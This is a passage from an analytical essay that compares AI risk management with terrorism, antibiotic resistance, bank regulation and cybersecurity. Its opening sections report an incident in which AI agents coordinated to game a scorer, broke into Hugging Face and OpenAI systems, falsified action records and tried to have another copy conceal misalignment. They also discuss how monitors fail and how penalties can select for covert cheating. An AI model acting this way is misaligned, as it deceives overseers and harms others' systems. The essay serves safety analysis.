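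This closely fits Brown and Cox's argument. An analyst who knew how OpenAI's scorer worked would have expected an agent with the right answer to submit it and stop. But the agents' own information about the scorer was wrong, and they acted on that information and did research to improve it. To predict the attack, an analyst would have needed to know what the agents believed about the scorer.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. One noted that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Within six minutes, another posted an instruction to go ahead. Over 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack soon joined in. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments so that the others could learn about the scorer, which a simple drive for a high individual score does not explain.

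At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained falsified outputs, though all the ones the investigators found were small, obvious trials. Whenever agents explained why they wanted to alter records, they were trying to fool the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In a representative example of the worst cases, an agent proposed a malicious software change under a misleading description.

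These findings about motive are provisional. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which agreed the scope with them and could remove non-public information from their report. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and they could not run the main model themselves. There was too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

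### Side effects of training and strategic intent

OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to training. In a training run that contributed to the main model, attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common and were sometimes rewarded. Unauthorised communication also increased, which OpenAI attributes to the model learning to cooperate in tasks that allowed it. On this account, the agents behaved like an adaptive hazard, repeating in a new setting behaviour that had been rewarded before.

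That explains where the habits came from, but the agents' conduct during the incident was strategic. They formed a theory of how the safeguard worked, tested it, divided up the work and accepted losses in exchange for information they could use later. Similarly, a burglar who learned his trade because it paid still chooses which house to rob. Brown and Cox's argument applies to any adversary that gathers information and acts on it, even one that doesn't hate its victims or plan for the distant future.

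If cheating is a side effect, developers should be able to reduce it by removing impossible tasks, rewarding agents for reporting that they are stuck, and repairing flawed scorers. But a system with a settled aim that conflicted with its developer's could treat these repairs as further obstacles and behave well until it had an opportunity to pursue that aim. The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence that AI agents can plan around a safeguard for days, but weak evidence that they have such an aim, because their schemes centred on passing a test and many agents stated them openly in reasoning that a scorer could have read.

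Attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to have another copy conceal evidence of misalignment are the one awkward exception to the case for side effects. These attempts were among the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR during the June evaluation. Concealment can also be a habit that training has rewarded, but whatever its cause, it will mislead an overseer who relies on the record.

### An adversary that developers can copy

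Unlike a terrorism analyst, an AI developer can, at least in part, read its adversary's reasoning as it plans, run it a thousand times against different defences, and change its aims. In the two-city example, a defender who could read the attacker's notes would know whether he had researched B, and would no longer need to hedge. With enough copies of the attacker, the defender could count how often he switched to A, and so measure the probabilities that Brown and Cox thought impossible to estimate.

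OpenAI used some of these powers after the incident. It searched the agents' actions and written reasoning, used what it found to improve its monitors, and locked away the main model's weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. The outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. No inquiry into a terrorist attack has had a comparable hour-by-hour record of what hundreds of participants were thinking.

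This is the best reason to expect AI to be easier to manage than a human adversary, but the advantage depends on developers looking in time. The first message OpenAI has identified on the agents' improvised boards dates from 12 May, during a training run. An internal team noticed some of the activity later that month, but the people who handled the security response in early July did not see its significance. Monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first message. By then the agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems and had then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

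Copying a model helps less if the copies recognise the test, because the developer then learns only how they behave under observation. Retraining can remove a behaviour or just make it harder to see, as METR described. Written reasoning is useful as long as it reflects what the system is doing, which is why METR values OpenAI's decision not to train against it. The agents' attempts to falsify records are a further risk, because the monitor and the investigator may both rely on the same log. One lesson in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is that controls for prevention, detection and mitigation should be independent of one another.

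Copies can also help each other. Agents that OpenAI had started separately shared discoveries and pooled their computing effort. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability would probably not have achieved the same results. A developer who tests one copy at a time would miss this cooperation.

For probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a strategic adversary is a different kind of hazard because the frequency of past failures no longer predicts future ones. AI shares this difference with terrorism, but a developer's access to the AI system could reduce it to a difference of degree if tests and records stay trustworthy. That access is greatest before release. Once people can download a model, the developer can no longer read the reasoning of the copies they run or retrain those copies, while users can retrain them for their own purposes.

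## Antimicrobial resistance: adaptation without strategy

Bacteria also get past the safeguards against them, but without knowing that the safeguards exist. Antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them, is the best-documented adaptive hazard. Doctors have dealt with it since antibiotics came into wide use in the 1940s, and that long record shows how well a regime can cope with a hazard that keeps changing.

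### How resistance spreads

An infection can contain billions of bacteria, and each has a small chance of miscopying its DNA when it divides. Most errors are harmful or make no difference, but a few protect against a drug. A resistant bacterium may make an enzyme that breaks the drug down, pump the drug out, or have a slightly different version of the molecule that the drug targets. Such bacteria often exist before treatment begins. The drug kills the susceptible bacteria around them, leaving more food and space for the survivors, whose descendants make up a growing share of the population.

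A drug can have this effect without killing every susceptible bacterium. Suppose that 0.1% of a population is resistant and that, at a low dose of the drug, resistant bacteria leave 10% more descendants per generation than the rest. The ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria starts at 1/999 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. It reaches 1, meaning half the population is resistant, after about 72 generations (ln 999 / ln 1.1). *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, can divide every 20 minutes in a laboratory, so 72 generations could take as little as a day.

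After 36 generations, the resistant strain is still only 3% of the population and easy to miss. If one bacterium in a million is resistant at the start, instead of one in a thousand, the strain takes only twice as long to reach half the population, about 145 generations.

Bacteria can also acquire resistance from one another. Many resistance genes sit on plasmids, small loops of DNA that one bacterium can copy into another, sometimes of a different species. A harmless gut bacterium can therefore pass resistance to a dangerous one. Some plasmids carry resistance to several drugs, so using any one of those drugs favours bacteria that resist them all.

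### What health authorities do about it

The regime tries to slow selection for resistance, because stopping it would mean giving up antibiotics. Stewardship programmes teach doctors to prescribe antibiotics only when they will help, and to prefer drugs that affect fewer kinds of bacteria. The World Health Organization (WHO) sorts antibiotics into "Access" drugs for common infections, "Watch" drugs that need closer control, and "Reserve" drugs for when others fail. Laboratories test samples from patients to track which drugs still work. Hospitals clean wards and isolate patients who carry resistant bacteria, while vaccines and clean water prevent infections that would otherwise need treatment.

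New drugs are supposed to replace those that stop working. However, a company that develops a powerful new antibiotic can expect to sell little of it, since health authorities want doctors to keep it in reserve.

In 2024, the United Nations General Assembly adopted targets for reducing resistance, but most countries have planned more than they have done. The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten of the 183 countries in a WHO survey had a national plan, but only 42 said their plan was funded, in operation and monitored. Just 36% had a national laboratory able to test for resistance in all the microbes that WHO tracks, compared with a target of 80% by 2030.

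### Fewer deaths per person, fewer drugs that work

The fullest estimates of the death toll come from the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project. Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, estimated that 4.71 million people died with a resistant infection in 2021. Of these "associated" deaths, an estimated 1.14 million were "attributable" to resistance, meaning they would not have happened if the same infections had responded to drugs.

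Attributable deaths fell from 19.8 per 100,000 people in 1990 to 14.5 in 2021. To explain the trend, the researchers calculated how much each factor would have changed the number of associated deaths between 1990 and 2019 if nothing else had changed:

| Factor | Effect on annual associated deaths |
|---|---|
| Population growth | +1,740,000 |
| Ageing | +792,000 |
| Lower death rate from sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection | −3,090,000 |
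| Changes in the types of infection and bacteria | +46,000 |
| Resistance in a larger share of deaths from these bacteria | +675,000 |
| Net change | +163,000 |

Resistance got worse, and societies offset the damage by preventing infections and treating sepsis better. Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from resistant infections fell by more than half among children under five, which Naghavi and colleagues link to vaccines and cleaner water, but rose by more than 80% among people aged 70 and over.

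The project forecasts 1.91 million attributable and 8.22 million associated deaths in 2050, with a total of 39.1 million attributable deaths between 2025 and 2050. Most of the increase in deaths comes from a larger and older population. The age-adjusted rate of attributable deaths falls from 14.2 per 100,000 in 2022 to 12.4 in 2050. However, the forecast extends past trends, so it would miss a sudden loss of the last effective drugs against a common infection.

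Better care and wider access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths by 2050, according to the same study, while a steady supply of new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, which have an extra outer membrane that keeps many drugs out, could prevent 11.1 million. This comparison overstates the advantage of better care, because the 92 million include people whose infections are not resistant. Still, it suggests that a society can greatly reduce the harm from an adaptive hazard without stopping the adaptation.

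The drugs themselves are becoming less effective. WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) found that about one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in 2023 was resistant. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in 40% of the combinations of bacterium and drug for which WHO could measure a global trend. The steepest well-established rise was in resistance to imipenem among bloodstream infections with *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a frequent cause of hospital infections. Imipenem is one of the carbapenems, which doctors use when other drugs fail. Resistance to it in these infections grew by about 15% a year, a rate that doubles it in five years.

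These figures are least reliable where resistance seems worst. Countries that test few patients tend to report more resistance, partly because their samples come from large hospitals that see the hardest cases. WHO thinks resistance may also actually be higher where health systems are weaker, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

European countries have better data, and their results are mixed. Europa Press' *Europa registra un aumento de infecciones sanguíneas por 'K. pneumoniae'* reports that antibiotic use fell by 5% between 2019 and 2025, against a target of a 20% cut by 2030. Bloodstream infections with carbapenem-resistant *Klebsiella* rose by 72%, although the target was a 5% reduction. Infections with MRSA, a form of *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists methicillin and related drugs, fell by 19% and were on course to meet their target. English hospitals had earlier used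 determined infection control to meet a 2004 government target of halving MRSA bloodstream infections by 2008.

England has also cut prescribing. Antibiotic use in its National Health Service fell by 10.7% between 2019 and 2025, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *Over 400 antibiotic-resistant infections each week in 2025*, but resistant bloodstream infections rose by 16.8%. Resistance might have grown faster without stewardship, but a moderate cut in use was not enough to reverse the trend.

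Replacement drugs are also becoming scarcer. The number of antibacterial products in clinical development fell from 97 in 2023 to 90 in 2025 (CIDRAP, *Reports identify weakness in global pipeline for new antibiotics, diagnostics*). Only 15 of the 90 are innovative (ESCMID, *WHO reports on antibacterial agents diagnostics and AMR surveillance*), and only five target the most critical resistant bacteria. Large research-based companies have cut their candidates from 92 to 60 since 2021 (CIDRAP, *Report highlights ‘spots of progress’ in a challenging landscape for new antibiotics*).

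On this evidence, the regime is keeping deaths in check while resistance grows. It can do so only as long as better prevention and care make up for the drugs that stop working.

### Why resistance has stayed manageable

Resistant bacteria often grow more slowly than susceptible ones when the drug is absent, because pumping out a drug uses energy and an altered molecule may do its normal job less well. Withdrawing a drug may therefore reverse the selection, although resistance usually declines more slowly than it rose. If resistance reduces the number of descendants by 1% per generation, a resistant strain that makes up half the population needs about 690 generations to fall back to 0.1%, nearly ten times as long as it took to rise in the earlier example. Further mutations can also remove the growth disadvantage.

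Using less of an antibiotic can reduce resistance to it, but not always. In 1995, Denmark banned avoparcin, an antibiotic that farmers gave to animals to make them grow faster. In one species of gut bacterium from chickens, resistance fell from about 73% of samples to 6% by 2000. In pigs, it barely changed until farmers also used less of another drug, tylosin, because the genes for resistance to the two drugs were linked. In the Swedish county of Kronoberg, doctors cut their use of the antibiotic trimethoprim by 85% for two years, but resistance to it in *E. coli* barely changed.

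Health authorities can also detect emerging resistance. A laboratory can grow bacteria from a patient, expose them to a drug and count the survivors. The bacteria cannot recognise the test and pretend to be susceptible. Genetic sampling can also show which resistance genes are spreading. Preliminary results in *Changing carbapenemase distribution in Klebsiella pneumoniae and Escherichia coli in the EU/EEA*, from the European Union's disease-control agency (ECDC), show that the NDM family of carbapenem-resistance genes has been replacing the KPC family since 2019. The change matters because some newer drugs work against bacteria with KPC but not against those with NDM.

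Bacteria do not plan, so they cannot save their resistance for the moment when it would do most harm. Drugs usually lose their effect over years, in some places before others, so doctors can switch to alternatives while researchers update their estimates. A five-year-old estimate of a drug's failure rate may be badly out of date, but a new sample will correct it. For the methods of risk management, resistance therefore differs from a passive hazard in degree, not in kind.

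Slow losses attract little attention. Jean-Pierre Nyemazi, WHO's interim head of antimicrobial resistance, told reporters that resistant infections had been killing people for years without raising the alarm that COVID-19 did. Few national plans are funded, which is consistent with his complaint.

### Penalties that select for hidden misbehaviour

AI training selects for behaviour that scores well. A developer that penalises the misbehaviour its monitors detect will mostly penalise misbehaviour that is easy to see.

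Suppose that a model cheats openly in 90,000 out of a million tasks and covertly in 1,000. A monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 10% of covert cheating, and each round of training replaces every case it catches with honest work:

| Rounds of training | Open cheating | Covert cheating | Share of all cheating that the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90,000 | 1,000 | 89% |
| 1 | 9,000 | 900 | 83% |
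| 2 | 900 | 810 | 52% |
| 3 | 90 | 729 | 19% |

Cheating has fallen by 99%, but nearly nine-tenths of the remaining cases are now covert, and the monitor misses most of them. This shift could have happened without the model intending it, just as bacteria become resistant to a drug without intending to.

Covert cheating becomes rarer in this example because honest work is not penalised and scores just as well. When a task is too hard to do honestly, covert cheating may score better than anything else the model can do. Training would then make covert cheating more common, as the drug made the resistant strain more common. Whether penalties eliminate or encourage hidden misbehaviour therefore depends largely on whether honest work can score as high.

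Some experimental evidence supports the more worrying outcome. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that they had trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it whenever a second model, reading its written reasoning, found an intention to cheat. After enough training, the model still cheated but stopped revealing the intention. The experiment shows that strong pressure on the reasoning itself can produce this effect, but not how often ordinary safety training does.

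In some respects, AI developers are worse off than doctors. Bacteria depend on random mutations, whereas most training methods calculate which changes to a model's weights will raise its score, so a rewarded habit can spread quickly through its behaviour. Resistance can also put bacteria at a disadvantage when the drug is absent, so it may fade once treatment stops. There is no good evidence that concealment puts a model at a similar disadvantage, which would make the concealment fade once it was no longer needed to avoid a penalty. Sampling a model's behaviour is also less dependable than sampling bacteria, because some models can recognise tests.

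Unlike hospitals, developers can choose the selection pressure. A hospital cannot treat an infection without exposing bacteria to the drug, but a developer can repair a flawed task so that cheating earns no reward. It can also keep one monitor out of training and use it only for measurement, much as doctors keep an antibiotic in reserve. Overuse can spoil this monitor too, because repeatedly retraining the model until the monitor flags nothing selects for models it cannot detect.

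A developer can also return to an earlier model, whereas a health authority cannot restore the bacterial populations of 1940. If covert cheating appeared late in training, the developer can restore a version saved before then and train it differently. But it must first discover the cheating and work out when it began, which is hardest when training has selected for cheating that escapes detection. It also loses any useful abilities the model gained after that version was saved.

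## Financial regulation: risk-takers who respond to the rules

Unlike bacteria, which evolve resistance to a drug without knowing it exists, banks read the rules and employ lawyers to find ways around them. They look for the most profitable business the rules allow and, unlike terrorists, have no wish to cause harm, but a crisis can follow when many of them choose the same business.

### Risk from inside the system

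On 10 June 2000, crowds filled London's new Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, and it swayed so violently that some people clung to the rails. Its engineers had allowed for the crowd's weight, but apparently not for people walking in step, which is almost impossible if everyone walks independently. But when the bridge moved a little, everyone adjusted their footing at the same moment, which pushed the bridge further and made them adjust again. In later tests, the movement grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, then sharply when ten more joined them.

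Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, use the bridge to explain the risk from shocks that a system itself generates or amplifies. It arises wherever people react to their surroundings and change them by reacting. Conventional risk models treat a market like roulette, where nobody's bet affects the wheel. Danielsson and Shin think a market in crisis is closer to poker, where players respond to each other's bets.

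Their examples include the stock market crash of 1987. Many funds used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling shares as prices fall to limit losses. It can protect one small fund, but funds worth about $100 billion, around 3% of the market, were following formal versions of it. From 14 to 16 October, prices fell by about 10%. The strategy then required sales of $12 billion, but the funds had sold only $4 billion by the weekend. On Monday, with the rest still to be sold, American shares fell by more than 20%. Nothing in past prices had indicated that buyers would disappear, because this many funds had never tried to sell at once.

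Banks' own risk models can have the same effect. After several calm years, the models show little risk, so banks borrow more and buy more assets. When prices fall, risk estimates rise at every bank at once, and the banks all sell. Safety rules can make this worse. In 2002, the British regulator relaxed a solvency test for life insurers because enforcing it could have made them sell shares into a falling market.

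### How banks reduce their measured risk

The main safeguard against bank failure is capital, the money that belongs to a bank's owners and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators compare it with the bank's assets, after multiplying each asset by a weight that reflects its supposed risk:

risk-weighted capital ratio = capital ÷ sum of (each asset × its risk weight).

The 1988 Basel Accord, the first international agreement on bank capital, set a minimum of 8% of risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank holds mortgages worth 100, with a risk weight of 50%. It needs 0.08 × 0.5 × 100 = 4 of capital. It then exchanges the mortgages for securities backed by a pool of similar mortgages. The securities have a risk weight of only 20% because a rating agency considers them very safe.

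| | Mortgages | Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Risk weight | 50% | 20% |
| Capital needed for 100 of assets | 4 | 1.6 |
| Assets as a multiple of capital | 25 | 62.5 |
| Fall in value that wipes out the capital | 4% | 1.6% |
| Assets to sell after a 1% fall in value | 24 | 61.5 |

The last row shows how avoiding the rule also makes a panic worse. After a 1% fall, the mortgages are worth 99 and the bank's capital is down to 3, enough to hold only 75 in mortgages. Unless it can raise more capital, it must sell 24. The bank with securities has only 0.6 in capital left, enough to hold 37.5 in assets, so it must sell more than half of what it owns.

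The example depends on the rating agency being right. The companies that issued the securities paid the agencies to rate them. Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's gave its highest rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities. It eventually downgraded 83% of the ones it had given that rating in 2006.

From 1996, regulators also let banks use their own models to calculate part of their capital requirement. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) describes how the Basel rules grew from 30 pages in 1988 to 347 in 2004, while the number of risk calculations at a large bank rose from fewer than ten to several million. Haldane and Madouros argue that this detail makes banks almost impossible to compare and gives them endless opportunities to move business to wherever the rules are most lenient.

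A bank can also end up with too little capital without trying to evade the rules. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, simulated a bank that estimated the risk of its loans from the previous five years of defaults. The rules aim for losses to exceed capital only once in a thousand years, but the simulated bank's losses did so about ten times as often, because its capital requirement shrank during periods with few defaults. The bank needed roughly 20 years of data to meet the target. The simulation left out a regulatory minimum on the risk estimates, which would have made such losses rarer, and any gaming by the bank, which would have made them more common.

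### What the ratios missed in 2008

Five large American institutions failed or needed a rescue merger in 2008: Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch, Wachovia and Washington Mutual. Andrew Kuritzkes and Hal Scott pointed out in 2009 that all five had last reported capital ratios between 12.3% and 16.1%, well above the 8% minimum.

Lehman had $639 billion of assets and $26 billion of equity, according to Stories.Finance's *Why Lehman Brothers Failed When It Did*, a ratio of about 25 to 1, as in the mortgage example. Records from the FCIC (2010), the official American inquiry into the crisis, show that on 16 June 2008 the Federal Reserve's monitor at Lehman had no adverse information to report about the bank's liquidity. On 12 September, bankers meeting to discuss Lehman's fate could not agree whether it was solvent, although the FCIC notes that it had just reported more equity than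 a year earlier. Lehman filed for bankruptcy three days later.

The leverage ratio, a cruder measure that divides capital by total assets regardless of their risk, would have given a better warning. Aikman and colleagues studied 116 of the world's largest banks, 42 of which failed or needed major government support between 2007 and 2009. Using a stricter definition of capital than the 8% rule, they found that the median risk-weighted ratio at the end of 2006 was 7.9% for banks that later failed and 8.3% for those that survived. The median leverage ratios were further apart, at 3.5% and 4.7%. The researchers also found the cut-off for each measure that best separated the two groups. The share of banks below the cut-off was about 40 percentage points higher among failed banks than among survivors for the leverage ratio, but only 22 points higher for the risk-weighted ratio. Both figures overstate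 how well the measures would have predicted failure, because the researchers chose the cut-offs knowing which banks had failed.

Haldane and Madouros had found much the same in an overlapping sample of large banks. But among some 8,500 mostly small American banks, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. Yang analysed 417 failures in *Predicting bank failures* and also found that the leverage ratio predicted failure better for large banks, while both ratios mattered for small ones.

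One explanation is that small banks hold simpler loans, whose risks are easier to weigh. Another is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) tested this by comparing North America with the rest of the world, because North American regulators, unlike most others, already enforced a leverage ratio before the crisis. Among large North American banks, the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor, while the leverage ratio was better in the rest of the world. This is consistent with a leverage limit pushing banks towards riskier assets, but Buckmann and colleagues caution that other differences between the regions could explain it.

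If banks adapt to any measure, replacing one ratio with another will not help for long. Buckmann and colleagues found that three ratios together, covering leverage, risk-weighted capital and stable funding, worked best when the aim was to catch more than 80% of failures. Grill, Lang and Smith, in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability*, found that a leverage requirement encourages banks to take slightly more risk, but the extra capital more than makes up for it. The evidence therefore favours using a simple limit, such as the leverage ratio, alongside the more complex risk-weighted one, since a bank that evades one may still breach the other.

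### How the reforms held up

Regulators adopted this approach after the crisis. The Basel III rules of 2010 raised the minimum for the best-quality capital from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets and added a further 2.5% buffer and a leverage ratio. They also required banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Many countries introduced stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would have enough capital left after a severe recession. Large banks also had to prepare resolution plans, which set out how the authorities could close the banks without interrupting essential services.

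In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, investors rushed to turn their assets into cash. The large banks survived with a great deal of help. The Federal Reserve bought about $1 trillion of government bonds in a month, and governments supported households and businesses that might otherwise have defaulted. In its *Evaluation of implemented Basel III standards*, the Basel Committee, the group of supervisors that writes the rules, acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effect of the reforms from the effect of this support.

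In its broader evaluation, the Basel Committee (2022) compared banks by how strong they had been just before the reforms, and credited the reforms with part of the later improvement in resilience. It found no considerable evidence that the reforms had harmed lending, but acknowledged that they had made regulation more complex. The committee was judging its own work, though it tried to exclude the effects of the general recovery from the crisis.

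Financial regulation faced a harder test in March 2023, when four banks with about $900 billion in combined assets closed or needed rescue within 11 days. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It invested its customers' deposits in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Accounting rules let it ignore many of these losses when calculating its capital because it intended to keep the bonds until they matured. By the end of 2022, the omitted losses were about $15 billion, almost as much as its equity.

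On 8 March, SVB announced a loss on bonds it had sold and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and its managers expected to lose another $100 billion the day after. The Basel Committee's *Report on the 2023 banking turmoil* (2023) compares this with earlier runs:

| Bank | Share of deposits lost | Days |
|---|---|---|
| SVB, 2023 (including withdrawals expected on the second day) | 85% | 2 |
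| Signature Bank, 2023 | 20% | 1 |
| Credit Suisse, 2023 | 21% | 90 |
| Northern Rock, 2007 | 20% | 4 |
| Washington Mutual, 2008 | 10% | 10 |

The 30-day rule assumes that a bank loses between 3% and 40% of its deposits, depending on their type. SVB was exempt from the rule, so its failure is stronger evidence against the exemption than against the rule. Supervisors had also identified many of SVB's problems before it failed. They had 31 unresolved criticisms of the bank, about three times as many as for similar banks. They spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement to fix the problems, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

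Credit Suisse is stronger evidence against the rules because they applied to it in full. On 15 March, the Swiss authorities confirmed that it met its capital and liquidity requirements. Four days later, they arranged its takeover by its rival UBS, using emergency legislation instead of its resolution plan. Years of scandals and losses had destroyed its clients' trust, which no ratio measured. *Lessons from the 2023 banking turmoil* (2026), from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, concludes that supervisors need to intervene early even when a bank meets every requirement.

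### Why the regime survives its failures

Banks have repeatedly outgrown or evaded the rules, yet depositors at SVB and Credit Suisse did not lose their money, mainly because a central bank can act as lender of last resort, lending to a bank that cannot pay all its depositors at once. A bank in a run is short of cash, and a central bank can create as much of its own currency as it needs. The Swiss authorities offered up to 200 billion francs in extra loans of this kind, half of it with a government guarantee.

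The authorities also have legal power over firms they can identify. When SVB failed on a Friday, the Bank of England used its powers to transfer the bank's British subsidiary to HSBC before the subsidiary opened on Monday. Audited accounts make such a sale possible, since a buyer has only days to judge what a bank is worth. But even audited accounts can leave a lot of room for disagreement, as Lehman's did.

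Finally, money can repair most of the direct damage. The American government guaranteed all deposits at SVB and Signature, including those above the normal insurance limit, so the banks' customers could keep paying their staff. Money repaired less of the damage after 2008, when millions of people lost jobs and homes, but economies recovered and governments had the chance to rewrite the rules.

### AI developers as regulated firms

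AI developers, like banks, have a commercial reason to meet safety rules as cheaply as possible. If a rule applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, a developer can stay just below the limit and let the model use more computing when it answers questions. If a rule depends on a test score, a developer can train for the test. Developers that pay their own assessors create the same conflict of interest that rating agencies had, even if the assessors are more careful.

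Supervisors know this problem well, and some of their remedies should carry over to AI. They can combine several measures, keep some tests secret and punish concealment. A leverage ratio works partly because it does not depend on the bank's own estimate of how risky its assets are. The closest equivalent for AI would be a limit that applies regardless of test results, such as forbidding any AI agent to move large sums or change critical software without a person's approval. Such limits would be needlessly restrictive for a safe system, as a leverage ratio is for a bank with safe assets. Gaming by developers is therefore a difference in degree. However, some models can recognise when they are being tested, a complication that has no equivalent in the assets banks hold.

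Supervisors also learned that they cannot judge a financial system one bank at a time. If thousands of companies use the same few frontier models to trade, set prices or order supplies, their decisions may move together in ways that tests of a single copy would not reveal. A stress test for AI would have to run many copies in the same simulated market, and it could still omit the scenario that causes a failure. The Federal Reserve's main stress scenario for 2022 assumed interest rates near zero, but SVB failed because rates rose.

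### Dependence without a lender of last resort

Societies may come to depend on AI as they depend on banks, for services that hospitals, shops and governments need every day. Suppose three companies provide these services, each handling 40 units of work with capacity for 50. If one has to withdraw its model, the other two can handle 100 of the 120 units, so a sixth of the work stops. If two models share a dangerous flaw and both have to be withdrawn, more than half of the work stops, and no central bank can create the missing capacity overnight.

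Like AI, electricity has no lender of last resort, so grid operators keep spare power stations ready instead. Governments could pay for reserve computing, keep older models that have a good safety record, and require hospitals to practise working without AI. These reserves would be expensive and limited, and they would have to exist before the emergency, but they would make an interruption in AI services a familiar kind of risk.

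A resolution plan would be harder to copy for AI. HSBC could take over SVB's British subsidiary because the subsidiary's assets were probably worth enough to repay every depositor. Another company could likewise take over a bankrupt AI developer's models, but if a model were unsafe, a new owner would not make it safe. The authorities would have to choose between running a model they distrusted and cutting off the people who relied on it. A developer that expected them to keep its model running would have less reason to fear the regulator, just as a bank does when it considers itself too big to fail.

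Money is also a poor remedy for the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because payments would not restore the bargaining power people had because they were needed. Financial rescue relies on a government that is still able and willing to act for the public, and in their account people could lose such a government.

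## Computer security: an unsolved risk that societies tolerate

Computer break-ins happen every day and nobody expects to end them, whereas bank runs are rare enough for regulators to study each one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026. It helped in 337 cases and classed 80 of those as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Businesses and governments still move more of their work onto computers, because they have usually been able to repair the damage at a price they are willing to pay.

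### Why security is never finished

An attacker needs only one usable flaw to get into a system, while the defender has to find every one. Suppose a system has 100 usable flaws and the defender finds and fixes each with 99% probability. The chance that none remains is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the next software update will bring new flaws.

This arithmetic overstates the attacker's advantage, because an intruder usually has to take more steps after getting in. If reaching anything valuable takes five more steps, and the defender has a 30% chance of noticing each one, the intruder has only a 17% chance of completing all five unnoticed (0.7⁵). Defenders who cannot fix every flaw can still stop many attacks by watching for intruders.

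Many organisations do neither well, because customers and suppliers bear much of the cost of a break-in. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, says in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* that "we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap".

### From discovery to restoration

Software companies, independent researchers and criminals all search for flaws. Many companies pay outsiders a reward, known as a bug bounty, for reporting one. By convention, the finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details only after giving it time, often 90 days, to write a patch. The maker then releases the patch, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it.

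Installing patches is the slow part, because an organisation has to know where it runs the software, check that the patch breaks nothing, and often interrupt a service. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that, once a patch existed, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, and about 8% were still open after a year. Mass exploitation typically began within five days of a flaw becoming public.

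Judging by these figures, attackers could gain more from AI by attacking many more targets at once than by starting sooner. Even if AI cut their delay from five days to nothing, the typical gap between attack and repair would grow only from 50 days to 55. Defenders could nearly close that gap by installing patches within a week.

The security company Mandiant found that the median time before victims discovered an intruder fell from 416 days in 2011 to 11 days in 2024. Better monitoring explains only part of the fall, because ransomware gangs reveal themselves when they lock up a victim's data and demand payment.

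Finally, the victim isolates the affected machines, wipes them, reinstalls the software from clean copies and restores its data from backups. This works only if the backups were out of the intruder's reach and date from before the break-in, or if the victim can check that they contain nothing harmful.

### What attacks cost

Nobody knows how much cybercrime costs. Americans reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024, about 0.06% of the country's output. The research firm Cybersecurity Ventures predicted worldwide costs of $10.5 trillion for 2025, more than 600 times as much. The FBI's figure leaves out unreported losses, while the worldwide estimate includes hard-to-value items such as lost productivity and damaged reputations.

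Surveys do not settle the matter, because a few large answers can dominate the total. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, researchers at Microsoft, showed in 2011 that if one person in a survey of 1,000 claims a $50,000 loss, the estimate for a population of 200 million rises by $10 billion, even if that person exaggerated or misremembered.

The damage from a single attack is easier to estimate. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that destroyed data but was disguised as ransomware. It was aimed at Ukraine but spread to companies around the world, even though Microsoft had released a patch three months earlier for one of the flaws it used. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, which took ten days. It could rebuild its network quickly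 partly because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one copy of a crucial directory, and only that copy survived.

In 2025, a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that the attack cost the economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, many of them suppliers. The British government guaranteed a loan of up to £1.5 billion to help the company and its suppliers.

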